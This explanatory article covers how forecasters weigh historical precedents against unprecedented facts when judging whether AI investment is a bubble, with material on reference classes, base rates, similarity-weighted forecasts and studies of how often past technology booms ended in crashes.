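# Weighing precedented and unprecedented facts when forecasting AI investment and capability progress

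## What a forecaster of AI has to combine

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) put dates and probabilities on the answers to questions such as whether companies will keep building data centres at the present pace, what AI systems will be able to do in two years, and how much of the value will reach the firms that paid for them. Some facts about AI resemble facts about earlier technologies, several of which attracted huge investment and then ended in a crash. Others have no close precedent, such as how fast AI companies' revenue has grown, or the use of AI systems to help build their successors. The two kinds of fact often support different forecasts, and forecasters have no agreed rule for how much weight to give each.

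### The dispute of late 2026

Two well-known economists disagreed about AI in the last weeks of 2026, after shares in AI companies had begun to fall. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Paul Krugman writes that AI is "utterly new" as a technology, but that bubbles have burst repeatedly for well over a century and economists know a good deal about the aftermath. (A bubble is, roughly, a rise in prices that later profits cannot justify.) Without judging whether AI is a bubble, he argues that if it is one and it bursts, a recession will almost surely follow, and then a slow recovery. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, he does take a position on whether AI is a bubble, though with less confidence than he had about the housing bubble twenty years earlier. He writes that nobody can be certain historical patterns will apply to so new a technology, "but they probably will".

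Nouriel Roubini, who made his name by warning of the 2008 financial crisis, argues in his Project Syndicate column *The AI Boom Is Not a Bubble* (2026) that people have vastly exaggerated the risk of a bubble. His optimism rests on the economic growth he expects from AI. In January, Bloomberg's *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026) reported his forecast that AI would lift American growth to as much as 4% a year by the end of the decade. By November, according to Proto Thema's *Η πάλαι ποτέ «Κασσάνδρα των αγορών» ξαναχτυπά*, he was talking of potential growth rising from 2% to 10% by mid-century, with unemployment perhaps reaching 80%. The United States has never sustained growth near 10% in peacetime. If Roubini is right, the dot-com years, when investors overpaid for internet companies and the Nasdaq index then lost about 70%, are a poor guide to what AI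 companies are worth.

So Krugman relies on precedent, while Roubini relies on unprecedented developments. Krugman's evidence is strongest on what happens after bubbles burst, but it can't show how likely a boom is to burst, because a collection of burst bubbles leaves out the booms that didn't. Roubini's growth rates are forecasts, so they aren't evidence that something new has already happened. Productivity is the only current measurement that both men use. Roubini said in January that it was already accelerating, while Krugman finds it only slightly above its 20-year average.

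### Precedented and unprecedented facts

A precedented fact about AI has close matches in earlier cases with recorded outcomes, such as share prices that rise very fast and then start to fall. An unprecedented fact lies outside the range of earlier cases or has no comparable measure in them. Minval Politika's retelling of a *Foreign Affairs* article gives two possible examples: about 30% of Americans use AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release, five times the share that used smartphones, the internet or electricity at a comparable stage, and AI companies earn three times what earlier digital technologies earned in their early years.

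Precedented and unprecedented facts differ in degree, and Krugman's main evidence falls somewhere between them. It is the "Buffett indicator", the total value of American shares divided by gross domestic product (GDP). The ratio is old and its past highs are on record, but at the end of September 2026 it was above all of them, and well above its level at the dot-com peak.

A forecast also depends heavily on which measure the forecaster picks. Kevin Hassett, Donald Trump's economic adviser, called AI "a completely different situation" from the dot-com bubble because AI companies make so much money. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Χάσετ* (2026) checks this against the prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the first nine months of 2026, the company generated $6.6 billion in cash from its operations but made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion. Pets.com, the dot-com era's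 best-known failure, had revenue of about $6 million in 1999 and raised some $90 million from private investors that year. The two companies differ enormously in size and cash flow, but much less in operating profit.

A change of units can also make an unprecedented case comparable to past ones. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977; published as a paper in 1979) gives the example of the cost of developing a novel product. No two such projects look alike in absolute terms, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are comparable even across quite different technologies, because over-optimistic planning is common to all of them. Similarly, AI investment may be unprecedented in dollars, but as a share of GDP it can be compared with investment in the railways.

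Even new things can have useful precedents. A 2003 article by Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman, quoted at length in Collins's *The outside view*, describes a manager planning a chemical plant with an untried process. Plants of any kind that used an untried process may be a better comparison than plants that make the same chemical, because the newness may matter more to the outcome than the product does. Frank Knight made the general point in 1921 in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, reproduced by Econlib, that it is hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single case as absolutely isolated where objective probability enters a calculation at all.

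Unprecedented facts can also support pessimistic forecasts. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, considers the spending on AI infrastructure the biggest he has seen in business, and so expects a correction to hurt more. In Financial Express' *‘AI capex is immense’* he adds that debt pays for a growing part of it, whereas shareholders bore most of the dot-com losses. He also says that the dot-com boom involved no huge capital spending, which is true of firms that built websites but not of the telecommunications companies that laid vast fibre-optic networks in the same years. Krugman names one of those companies, WorldCom, as an example of what could happen to today's AI companies. The AI spending looks less new if the comparison includes the telecoms.

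### Outside view, inside view and probability

Collins retells the story that introduced many people to the vocabulary of forecasting. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum and textbook on decision making. He asked the members how long they would need to finish a draft, and all of them answered between 18 and 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team delivered after eight years, and nobody ever used the result.

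The similar teams are a reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups the present one. The 40% is a base rate, the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. "Seven to ten years, if they finish" is the outside view, a forecast from the outcomes of similar cases, and "18 to 30 months" is the inside view, a forecast from the details of the case at hand. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people strongly tend to treat their problems as unique, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic because it ties them to plans and scenarios. People rarely notice how the risks in a plan accumulate. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all go well is only 60%.

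Kahneman and Tversky accept that the outside view is sometimes unavailable. They call some problems "essentially unique", with little or no record of similar outcomes. Their examples, both technological, are the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. For such problems, the expert has only the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky criticise people for relying on those details alone even when a record exists.

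Forecasters often write a probability p as odds, p/(1−p), which are easy to update with new evidence. A 20% chance of a crash is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. If an observation is twice as likely in booms that crash as in booms that do not, its Bayes factor is 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 1 to 2, which raises the probability to 33%. Using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, turns this multiplication into addition.

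Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a probability of x% happen about x% of the time. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which they announce a 70% chance of rain. Most people are poorly calibrated. When they give a range that they are 98% sure contains some unknown number, the number should fall outside it 2% of the time, but Kahneman and Tversky report that this typically happens more than 25% of the time. Calibration gets worse the less people know. In one test, 28% of the ranges given for the air distance between New Delhi and Peking missed the true figure, compared with 15% for London and Tel Aviv, which are about equally far apart. Weather forecasters were the exception, because they face similar patterns repeatedly and learn the result the next day. Forecasters of technology booms get very little practice of that kind, and a single pundit's public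 record is no substitute for it. Roubini was right about 2008 and wrong when he judged it very likely that Greece would leave the euro in 2012 or 2013, but two forecasts are far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

### Five quantities that people run together

"Is AI a bubble?" mixes at least five things, each with its own measure and its own history.

| Quantity | What it is | Measures and related terms |
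| --- | --- | --- |
| Share prices | What investors pay now for a claim on future profits | A run-up is at least a doubling within two years; a crash is a fall of at least 40% within two years |
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Companies' spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips | An investment fall is a year in which real spending on the technology's equipment and buildings is lower than the year before |
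| AI revenue | What customers pay for AI products | Dollars per year, or a run rate: the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year |
| Measured capability | What AI models can do in tests | Test scores, or the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% |
| Economic effect | What AI changes in the economy at large | Growth of GDP and of output per hour, employment |

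The thresholds for a run-up and a crash are conventions, and some studies use different ones. By the crash threshold in the table, the 27% fall that Krugman reports for the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centres) was not yet a crash.

The five can move differently in response to the same event. If a newcomer released a model that did nearly everything the best model does at a tenth of the price, the best test score would not change. Chip shares would drop the same morning, because investors would expect buyers to need less computing power. Capex for the year would hardly change, because companies would have already signed the contracts. If use of AI tripled at the new price, revenue would fall by 70%, but the economic effect would grow because firms would be getting three times as much use out of the technology.

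All of this is plausible. When chip shares fell, Krugman suggested that investors might be reacting more to the realization that AI doesn't need so much computing than to disappointment in what it can do. In Platypus Economics' *Anthropic's IPO, Tech Outages, and Are We In A Bubble*, the economist Justin Wolfers says that competition could make AI enormously useful and cheap but leave its developers with little profit.

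Sceptics most often compare capex with revenue. When Krugman (2026) talked with the economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman on 12 November, Bernstein put the industry's capex since 2024 at more than $1 trillion, with about $6 trillion planned through 2030, and its revenue so far at a little under $300 billion. He said revenue would have to be $2–3 trillion to justify the spending. A rough calculation gives $1.7 trillion a year before electricity and staff costs. Chips last five to six years, so $6 trillion of equipment loses about $1.1 trillion of value a year, and a 10% return adds $0.6 trillion. The $300 billion is the weak figure in the comparison, because Bernstein's wording leaves unclear whether he means one year's revenue or the total since 2024.

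Furman's reply, which concerned share prices, explains why a gap of this size does not settle the matter. A share price reflects the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and the most likely outcome can be far below that average. For example, a company might have a 10% chance of becoming worth 20 times its present price and a 90% chance of losing nine-tenths of its value. On average it would be worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.09 times its present price. Someone who predicted a collapse would have a 90% chance of being right, even though the shares were cheap. Forecasters cannot use past cases to check whether the 10% is anywhere near correct for an AI company, because no earlier company had such an outcome within reach.

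Capex and GDP growth can also diverge. Chapman's *'Terrifies me'*, a summary of the same conversation, reports Furman's estimate that the United States imports about 75% of what goes into data-centre investment. On that estimate, a $100 billion cut would directly reduce American GDP by only about $25 billion. Most of the remaining loss would fall on Taiwan and Korea.

### Two opposite errors

A forecaster can go wrong by treating AI as just another case. Furman admitted making this kind of mistake with Tesla. In April 2017 Tesla's market value passed those of Ford and General Motors, although it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year against their roughly 10 million, and he called it a bubble. The shares have since risen by about 2,000%. Tesla's price was absurd by comparison with other carmakers, but that turned out to be the wrong comparison for investors to make.

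*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) makes the same charge about capability, blaming "exponential blindness" for people's repeated underestimates of AI. Its example is a University of Pennsylvania preprint, which argued that the time horizons measured by the research organisation METR were about to level off instead of doubling every five to seven months. On the day the preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the trend. The essay treats this as a refutation, which is too strong. The new models are evidence against a plateau that had already begun, but growth that will level off later looks much the same beforehand as growth that continues.

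The opposite error is to dismiss history because "this time is different". Kahneman and Tversky found that anything that makes a problem seem more unique strengthens the tendency to ignore base rates, and they single out detailed knowledge of the case and intense involvement in it. People who build AI systems, or who follow them daily, have both. Their lists of differences may be accurate, but a difference should change the forecast only if it separates AI from the earlier booms that ended badly. Being real and important doesn't set AI apart, because the internet was too, and according to the *Foreign Affairs* article, a 2018 study found a bubble around every one of the most radical innovations of the past two centuries. A feature that all the cases share has a Bayes factor of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

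Wolfers illustrates the danger of a smooth record with a turkey that is fed every day and reasonably expects to be fed the next, until Thanksgiving. The turkey knew only its own past, and the fate of other turkeys would have warned it. The example therefore doesn't support the usual moral that the past is a bad guide.

### The steps of a forecast

These considerations determine the order of a forecaster's work. The question "Will real spending on AI data centres be lower in 2028 than in 2027?" can serve as an example.

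1. Name one quantity, one threshold and one date. The example asks about an investment fall, so a crash in share prices would not settle it.
2. Choose the historical cases, and fix the rule for including them before looking at how they ended.
3. Count the outcomes, which gives the base rate, and look up how earlier forecasts about AI itself turned out.
4. Take each fact that seems to set AI apart and test whether it really lies outside the range of the earlier cases, on more than one measure and in more than one unit.
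5. Where the quantity has a record of its own, as capex and time horizons do, extend the trend and attach an error to it that grows with the distance.
6. Combine the results into one probability. New facts enter as Bayes factors on the base-rate odds. Where two models of the situation compete, a mixture forecast averages them by how far the forecaster trusts each: 20% from one model with a weight of 0.6 and 50% from another with a weight of 0.4 make 32%.
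7. Check the answer against the forecasts for the other quantities. Someone who expects spending to fall by half and capability to keep its pace needs a reason why the computing power will not be missed.
8. Write the probability down with its date, and score it when the outcome is in.

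## Choosing the historical cases to compare with

The choice of historical cases can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster does afterwards. Comparing AI with railways and fibre-optic networks gives a high starting estimate of the chance that investment will fall, while comparing it with the software industry gives a low one. Both comparisons are reasonable, because AI companies build vast infrastructure and also sell software.

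### The reference class problem

The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical Englishman called John Smith, who has consumption and is deciding whether to live in Madeira. In the example, living there harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. Records of Englishmen with consumption in Madeira would help, if they existed, but Smith also belongs to other classes based on his age, occupation and family history.

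Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects everyone who uses probabilities, not only those who define probability as frequency. Those who define it as degree of belief can avoid choosing a class, but then their theory doesn't explain why anyone should act on the number. Hájek himself thinks every probability is conditional. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and there is no "real" chance behind the two. Hájek concedes that Smith still has to decide which to act on.

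Like Smith, AI belongs to several classes, each with a different base rate. It can be grouped with infrastructure booms, general-purpose technologies such as electricity, software industries, or earlier AI research, whose broken promises have led funders to withdraw before. A narrower class, such as infrastructure that rich companies built mostly out of their own profits and had to replace every six years, would resemble AI more closely but might contain one case or none.

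Insurers can partly escape the reference class problem because they make thousands of predictions and can check them against the results in many overlapping groups. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for anyone predicting at that scale but can't solve it for an individual case, which is what a forecaster of the AI boom has.

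Some reference classes are still worse than others, because cases belong together only if they share something that affects the outcome. *The Outside View's Domain* quotes an argument from Plato's *Phaedo* that the living must come from the dead, since life and death are opposites, like sleeping and waking, which come from each other. Sleep and death both have opposites, but what wakes a sleeper doesn't revive the dead, so the class of things with opposites is useless for predicting what happens after death.

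### A procedure for choosing cases

The forecaster should begin by defining the outcome precisely, because a change of wording can shift the forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. For investment, the outcome can again be a fall in real spending on AI data centres in 2028.

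The forecaster should next list candidate cases, before looking at how they ended. The rule for inclusion should use only facts that people could see at the time. "Every technology since 1800 that absorbed more than 1% of a large country's GDP in a single year" meets this test and includes quiet successes as well as famous crashes. "Every great technology bubble" relies on hindsight, because people mostly call a boom a bubble after it has burst. Making a list takes less work than executives tend to assume. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* describes how Kalev Sepp, a former American special-forces officer, assembled 53 counterinsurgency conflicts resembling the war in Iraq, with their strategies and outcomes, in little more than 36 hours.

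The forecaster then scores each case for similarity to AI, on features that plausibly affect the outcome. Payden & Rygel's *Bubble Talk* (2026), by an American asset manager, offers several candidates:

- **Who pays.** Shareholders provided most of the money for Britain's railways in the 1840s. American shale-oil producers in the 2010s spent more than their entire operating cash flow on drilling and borrowed most of the difference at high interest.
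- **Whether the demand already exists.** Telecoms companies laid fibre in the late 1990s because they believed that internet traffic doubled every three months. It didn't, and less than 10% of the fibre was in use. AI companies can at least observe how much computing power their customers and researchers use now.
- **Size.** Railway companies made up 71% of the value of the British stock market in 1848. The seven largest American technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500 index.

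Payden & Rygel published this in March, before the fall in AI shares, and nearly all the differences they list make AI look safer. A fair list also needs features that could make AI look riskier. For example, railways and fibre stayed useful for decades after the investors had lost their money, whereas AI chips last five or six years. The forecaster has to score every case on every feature. Otherwise, they can reject each comparison in turn by citing whichever feature sets AI apart.

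Knowing how a boom ended makes it hard to score its similarity to AI fairly, since anyone who expects AI to crash will see a close resemblance to the dot-com boom. One remedy is to have someone else score each boom from a description of it at its height that omits its name and how it ended. This works for obscure booms, but the scorer would probably recognize the railways.

The scores become weights in an average. If case i has similarity score sᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if investment fell and 0 if it did not, the forecast is

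p = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

If five cases score 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 for similarity to AI, and investment fell in the cases that scored 8 and 5, the simple base rate is 2/5, or 40%. The weighted base rate is 13/24, or 54%, because the cases where investment fell are more like AI on average. The economists Antoine Billot, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler derived this kind of formula from one main assumption, that a forecast based on two sets of cases together should be a weighted average of the forecasts based on each set alone.

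### How far the weights move the answer

Forecasters can also take a weighted average across whole classes of historical cases. Suppose that investment fell in 50% of infrastructure booms, 20% of general-purpose technologies and 6% of software industries over the relevant period. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimated probability that AI investment falls is 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 6% = 32.2%, though other weights can give very different estimates.

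| Infrastructure (50%) | General-purpose (20%) | Software (6%) | Probability of a fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19% |

Reasonable people could defend any of these rows, and the highest answer is twice the lowest. Moving a tenth of the weight from software to infrastructure adds 4.4 percentage points, a tenth of the gap between their base rates. The weights therefore matter much more when the base rates are far apart, so it helps to compare those rates before arguing about whether AI is "really" software.

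Changing the weights can't move the answer below 6% or above 50%, but adding another class can. Suppose the forecaster adds the AI field's own earlier disappointments, with a base rate of 80% and a weight of 0.2, and scales down the other weights so that the total stays at 1. The probability rises from 32% to 42%, which is higher than in any row of the table. Leaving a class off the list gives it a weight of zero, and few forecasters would defend that weight if they had to write it down.

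### What the experiments found

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether experts predict better when they have to set out their comparisons. Their 2004 working paper of the same title gives the details. The researchers described eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts only picked an outcome. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matched its ending to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated conflict as that expert's forecast.

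The unaided experts were right 32% of the time, hardly better than the 28% they would have scored by guessing. The structured forecasts were right 46% of the time and did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Experts who could think of only one comparison scored 38%, while those with two or more scored 56%. Those with at least two comparisons and direct experience of the closest one did best, at 60%, but they made only 23 forecasts. Long experience of managing conflicts didn't help.

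Some of this may reflect who took part. Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to the two methods at random, and the structured questionnaire took more effort, so it may have attracted more careful people. One of their results is harder to explain this way, because it involves two sets of forecasts from the same experts' answers. In 22 cases, experts listed their comparisons and then made a prediction that contradicted them. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the forecasts that the researchers derived mechanically from those comparisons were right 45% of the time, so the gain came from using what the experts had written down.

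When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 comparisons instead of using each expert's closest one, accuracy fell to about 40%, whether or not they weighted the comparisons by similarity. This seems to count against similarity weighting, but the task was to name one outcome, and a single close match may do that well. A forecaster who wants the probability of an investment fall needs more than one case, because a single case can only give 0% or 100%.

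In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) studied private-equity investment decisions and found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few cases that the decision maker knew well. McKinsey describes an exercise that shows why it might. A group at a private-equity company forecast the return on a current investment by working through its milestones, and the median answer was about 50%. The group then filled in a table of comparable investments and saw that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The group would have needed a good reason to keep its forecast, although the comparison didn't prove it wrong.

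Lovallo and colleagues also tested similarity weighting on film revenues, where it beat regression models. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes such a test. Ordinary filmgoers read short summaries of 19 new films, covering the plot, the stars and other main features, and judged how similar each was to earlier releases. Each film's forecast was the average revenue of the earlier ones, weighted by similarity. These forecasts were on average twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and were especially good for identifying films that would earn little.

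This is encouraging for the method, but films are much easier to forecast than AI. Studios release many films every year, and their revenue is known within months. There have been perhaps a few dozen large technology booms in two centuries, and nobody has tested similarity-weighted forecasts on them. Even for ordinary products, the evidence is mixed. Green and Armstrong cite a 1993 marketing study in which structured use of past cases predicted the sales of two products no better than an expert buyer did.

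### How a list of cases goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to choose cases because they crashed. Suppose there were 20 large technology booms and investment collapsed after 8 of them, a base rate of 40%. A forecaster who works from histories of financial manias might find all 8 collapses but only 2 of the 12 booms that ended quietly, and would calculate a base rate of 80% even though every case on the list was accurate. Payden & Rygel mention one boom that such histories leave out, the building of cloud data centres in the 2010s. Sceptics thought the spending excessive for years, but it did not end in a crash.

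Cloud computing has its own weakness as a comparison, because the same companies went straight from building for the cloud to building for AI, and it isn't clear that the cloud boom has ended. Green and Armstrong give an example of an unfinished case that misled a regulator. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on the record of Milford Haven in Wales, which it considered the most comparable site. But Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

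The agency was also wrong to stop at one case. Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist, studied this habit in *Analogies at War* (1992), which covers America's decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. Officials who had the Korean War in mind expected American force to hold back North Vietnam. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought of the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu and expected failure. Ball turned out to be right, but nobody could have known that from the comparison alone, and most of his colleagues found Korea more persuasive. Payden & Rygel apply Khong's warning to investors, who can always switch to another analogy when one stops working.

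Mauboussin and Callahan (2023) write in *Pattern Recognition* that recalled analogies mislead because people remember too few cases and the similarities they notice are often superficial. Business people also rely on very few cases. When McKinsey asked the head of a major film studio how many earlier films he typically used to forecast a new one's revenue, he said one, and that he had never used more than two.

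A long list of cases can also contain few independent ones. Investors financed internet companies, fibre-optic networks and telecoms equipment makers on the same beliefs about internet traffic, and all three collapsed soon after 2000. Listing them as separate cases counts one event three times. If n cases have an average correlation of r with one another, they contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten booms with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10/5.5, or fewer than two, independent booms. The standard error of a 50% base rate is about 16 percentage points with ten independent cases but about 37 with the correlated ones, which makes the base rate much less informative.

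Nobody can measure r precisely for historical booms, so a practical solution is to group the cases that shared investors, lenders or a central belief, and give each group the weight of a single case. Classes can also overlap. Railways were both an infrastructure boom and a general-purpose technology, so a forecaster who puts them in both classes gives them more influence than the stated weights suggest.

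### Kokotajlo's objection

In the forum post *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and led the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that people had stretched the term to cover almost anything. It originally meant counting similar cases, but people also used it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for their own biases, and dismissing a conclusion because it sounded like science fiction. Research supports some of these practices much better than others, and calling them all "the outside view" gives the weaker ones undeserved credibility. Kokotajlo proposed that people drop the phrase and name the method they are using.

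He was right about the phrase. "The outside view is that AI is a bubble" might rest on a count of 20 booms or on a memory of Pets.com, and a listener can't tell which. But the objection is much weaker against a written list with its inclusion rule, scores and weights, because other people can check it. A critic can add cloud computing, merge the telecoms cases, halve the weight on infrastructure and recalculate. Two forecasters who do this may still end up at 19% and 40%, as in the table above, but they would at least know that they disagree about how closely AI resembles software, and could look for evidence on that.

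## How often past technology investment booms ended in a crash

Published estimates of how often a boom ends in a crash range from about 10% to about 80%. Most of the gap comes from differences in how researchers defined a boom and a crash, and in how long they waited for the crash. These estimates all concern share prices. Comparable statistics on falls in investment are scarce, so a forecaster who wants to know whether companies will stop building has to rely on individual cases, such as Britain's railways and America's telecoms companies.

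### Industries whose shares doubled

The economist Eugene Fama has long doubted that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), using American industries from 1926 to 2014 and foreign sectors from 1985. They counted an industry as having a price run-up if its shares had risen by more than 100% in two years, had beaten the market by more than 100 percentage points over those two years, and had risen by at least 50% in five years. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years (both definitions are from CXO Advisory's *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns*, 2024).

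Of the 40 American run-ups that qualified, 21 (53%) ended in a crash. Crashes were more common after larger run-ups. AdvisorAnalyst's *Can You Predict Bubbles?* (2017), citing a draft of the study, reports that 20% of industries crashed after a rise of 50%, 53% after a rise of 100%, and 80% after a rise of 150%. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry's shares lost at least 20% in a single month.

Fama was nevertheless right that average returns were not unusually low after a run-up. If half the industries lose 40% and the other half gain 60%, the average return is 10%, and an investor who sold every booming industry would gain nothing. Investors could do better by being selective, because Greenwood and colleagues found that volatility, trading volume, the issue of new shares and the path of the price all helped predict which run-ups would end in a crash.

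Forty cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent, because several industries boomed together in the late 1920s and again in the late 1990s. An average correlation of only 0.1 would make the 40 run-ups equivalent to about eight independent ones, by the formula for correlated cases in the previous section. The standard error of the 53% crash rate would then rise from 8 percentage points to 17.

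Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the original study with nearly the same definition of a boom. They used data on 68 industries from 1871 to 1938, a period the original study mostly did not cover, and on 49 industries from 1926 to 2024. They found 52 booms in the older data and 48 in the newer. In both sets, prices on average levelled off after a boom instead of collapsing, but crashes were more frequent than usual.

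The two teams disagree about whether a run-up also makes a further boom more likely. Greenwood and colleagues found that it raises only the chance of a crash, while Goetzmann and colleagues found that it raises the chance of both. Goetzmann's team explains that an industry whose shares have just doubled is usually one whose shares move a lot, so large gains and large losses are both more likely than in an industry with steadier share prices. The disagreement matters a great deal to an investor in AI shares, but less to someone who only wants the probability of a crash.

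### Whole stock markets

Crashes look much rarer in studies of entire markets. Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2015) examined sudden rises in 42 stock markets around the world from the start of the twentieth century to 2014. NBER's *Market Bubbles* (2016) summarises what happened after a market doubled in a single year. Goetzmann puts the chance of a crash wiping out the whole gain at about 10%, and found that crashes were only slightly more common after a boom than at other times.

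The 2026 study by Goetzmann's team extends the American record back to 1792. The researchers looked at what followed every month in which the market stood well above its level three years earlier.

| Rise over three years | Episodes | Another rise of the same size within five years | Loss of the whole gain within five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or more | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% or more | 158 | 30 | 29 |
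| 100% or more | 65 | 7 | 10 |

Goetzmann and colleagues conclude that booms of every size more often lead to further booms than to full reversals. Their own counts contradict this for the largest rises, where reversals outnumber further doublings by 10 to 7. Reversals were also more common in the first year after a 50% rise, by 23 to 14.

The episodes overlap, because one good decade produces dozens of qualifying months. The 65 doublings may therefore reflect only a few historical events, and the researchers call any precise odds from such numbers "anecdote, not evidence". They also seem to have compared prices at the end of each period, since some of their counts of further losses shrink as the period gets longer. If so, a market that lost its whole gain and then recovered by the fifth year doesn't appear as a reversal.

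The United States is a flattering case, too. Its market grew from obscurity to dominate the world, while Russia's disappeared in 1917.

### Why the rates differ

The booms and crashes of individual industries partly cancel out across a whole market. In 232 years, the American market never doubled within twelve months, but individual industries did so repeatedly.

The definition of a bad ending matters as much. If a share price doubles and then falls by 40%, it's still 20% above where it started. Greenwood's definition of a crash would include that fall, but Goetzmann's definition of a reversal would not. In the dot-com years, for example, a broad index of American shares rose from 1,518 in December 1996 to 3,191 in September 2000, then fell to a low of 1,739 in March 2003 (Advisor Perspectives, 2017). It had lost 46% from its peak but was still about 15% above its 1996 level.

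A longer window raises the crash rate even if the risk in each period stays the same. A 6% chance of a crash in any half-year becomes 22% over two years and 46% over five, if the half-years are independent. With no deadline, the rate can approach 100%. Livewire Markets' *Valuing AI* republishes an analysis by the investment firm GMO, which calls any asset a bubble when its price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. Among more than 300 such bubbles, GMO identified only a few lasting shifts, such as the rise in oil prices after 1970. But GMO expects prices to return to trend "sooner or later", which is too indefinite for a 2028 forecast. If GMO fitted the trend to the whole price history, later falls also affected which earlier prices counted as bubbles.

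Borrowing also changes the odds of a crash. A 2020 study of postwar financial crises around the world, described by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the probability of a crisis within three years was about 40% when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly in the same sector. Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, found a similar pattern with an experimental tool it built with the AI model Claude, according to Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni’s Meter Sees AI Bubble, But No Burst Yet*. The tool scores signs of a bubble, such as high valuations, separately from credit growth and rising interest rates, which the firm treats as triggers. Since 1965, a bear market (usually a fall of at least 20%) had begun within two years of only 9% of the 54 quarters with a high bubble score and a low trigger score, compared with 42% of quarters when both scores were high.

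In the autumn of 2026 the tool gave a bubble score of 83 out of 100 and a trigger score of 34, which puts AI in the 9% group. This is weak reassurance, because 9% of 54 quarters is only about five quarters, which could all belong to one or two bear markets. The firm also already knew about the past crashes when it designed the tool.

| Study | What boomed | Bad ending | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
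| Greenwood and colleagues | US industries, up 100% in two years | Fall of 40% within two years | 53% |
| Greenwood and colleagues | US industries, up 150% in two years | Fall of 40% within two years | 80% |
| Goetzmann | National markets, up 100% in one year | Loss of the whole gain | About 10% |
| Goetzmann and colleagues | US market, up 100% in three years | Loss of the whole gain within five years | 15% |
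| Yardeni Research | US market, high bubble score, low trigger score | Bear market within two years | 9% |
| Yardeni Research | US market, both scores high | Bear market within two years | 42% |

Forecasts about the shares of AI chipmakers should start from the industry rates, and forecasts about the S&P 500 should start from the market rates. These starting estimates can differ fivefold, before any adjustment for facts about AI.

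### Which innovations attract speculators

Studies of share prices begin with a boom, so they can't show how many important technologies never had one. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), business-school professors Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch examined 88 technologies from a period of about 150 years and compared those that attracted speculation with those that didn't.

They attribute the difference to four factors that make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about how a technology will make money and for whom, because nobody can refute an optimist while the business model is unknown. The second is "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology, which let the public bet on it directly. The third is inexperienced investors, and the fourth is a good story. Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic gave aviation one, and small investors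 rushed to buy aircraft shares.

The marketing scholar Alina Sorescu and three colleagues looked for stock market bubbles around 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), they reported bubbles in about 73% of cases, with larger ones around the more radical innovations. This rate is far higher than Goetzmann's because Sorescu's team measured how often a bubble appeared at any time around a major innovation, while Goetzmann measured how often a boom that had already happened went on to reverse.
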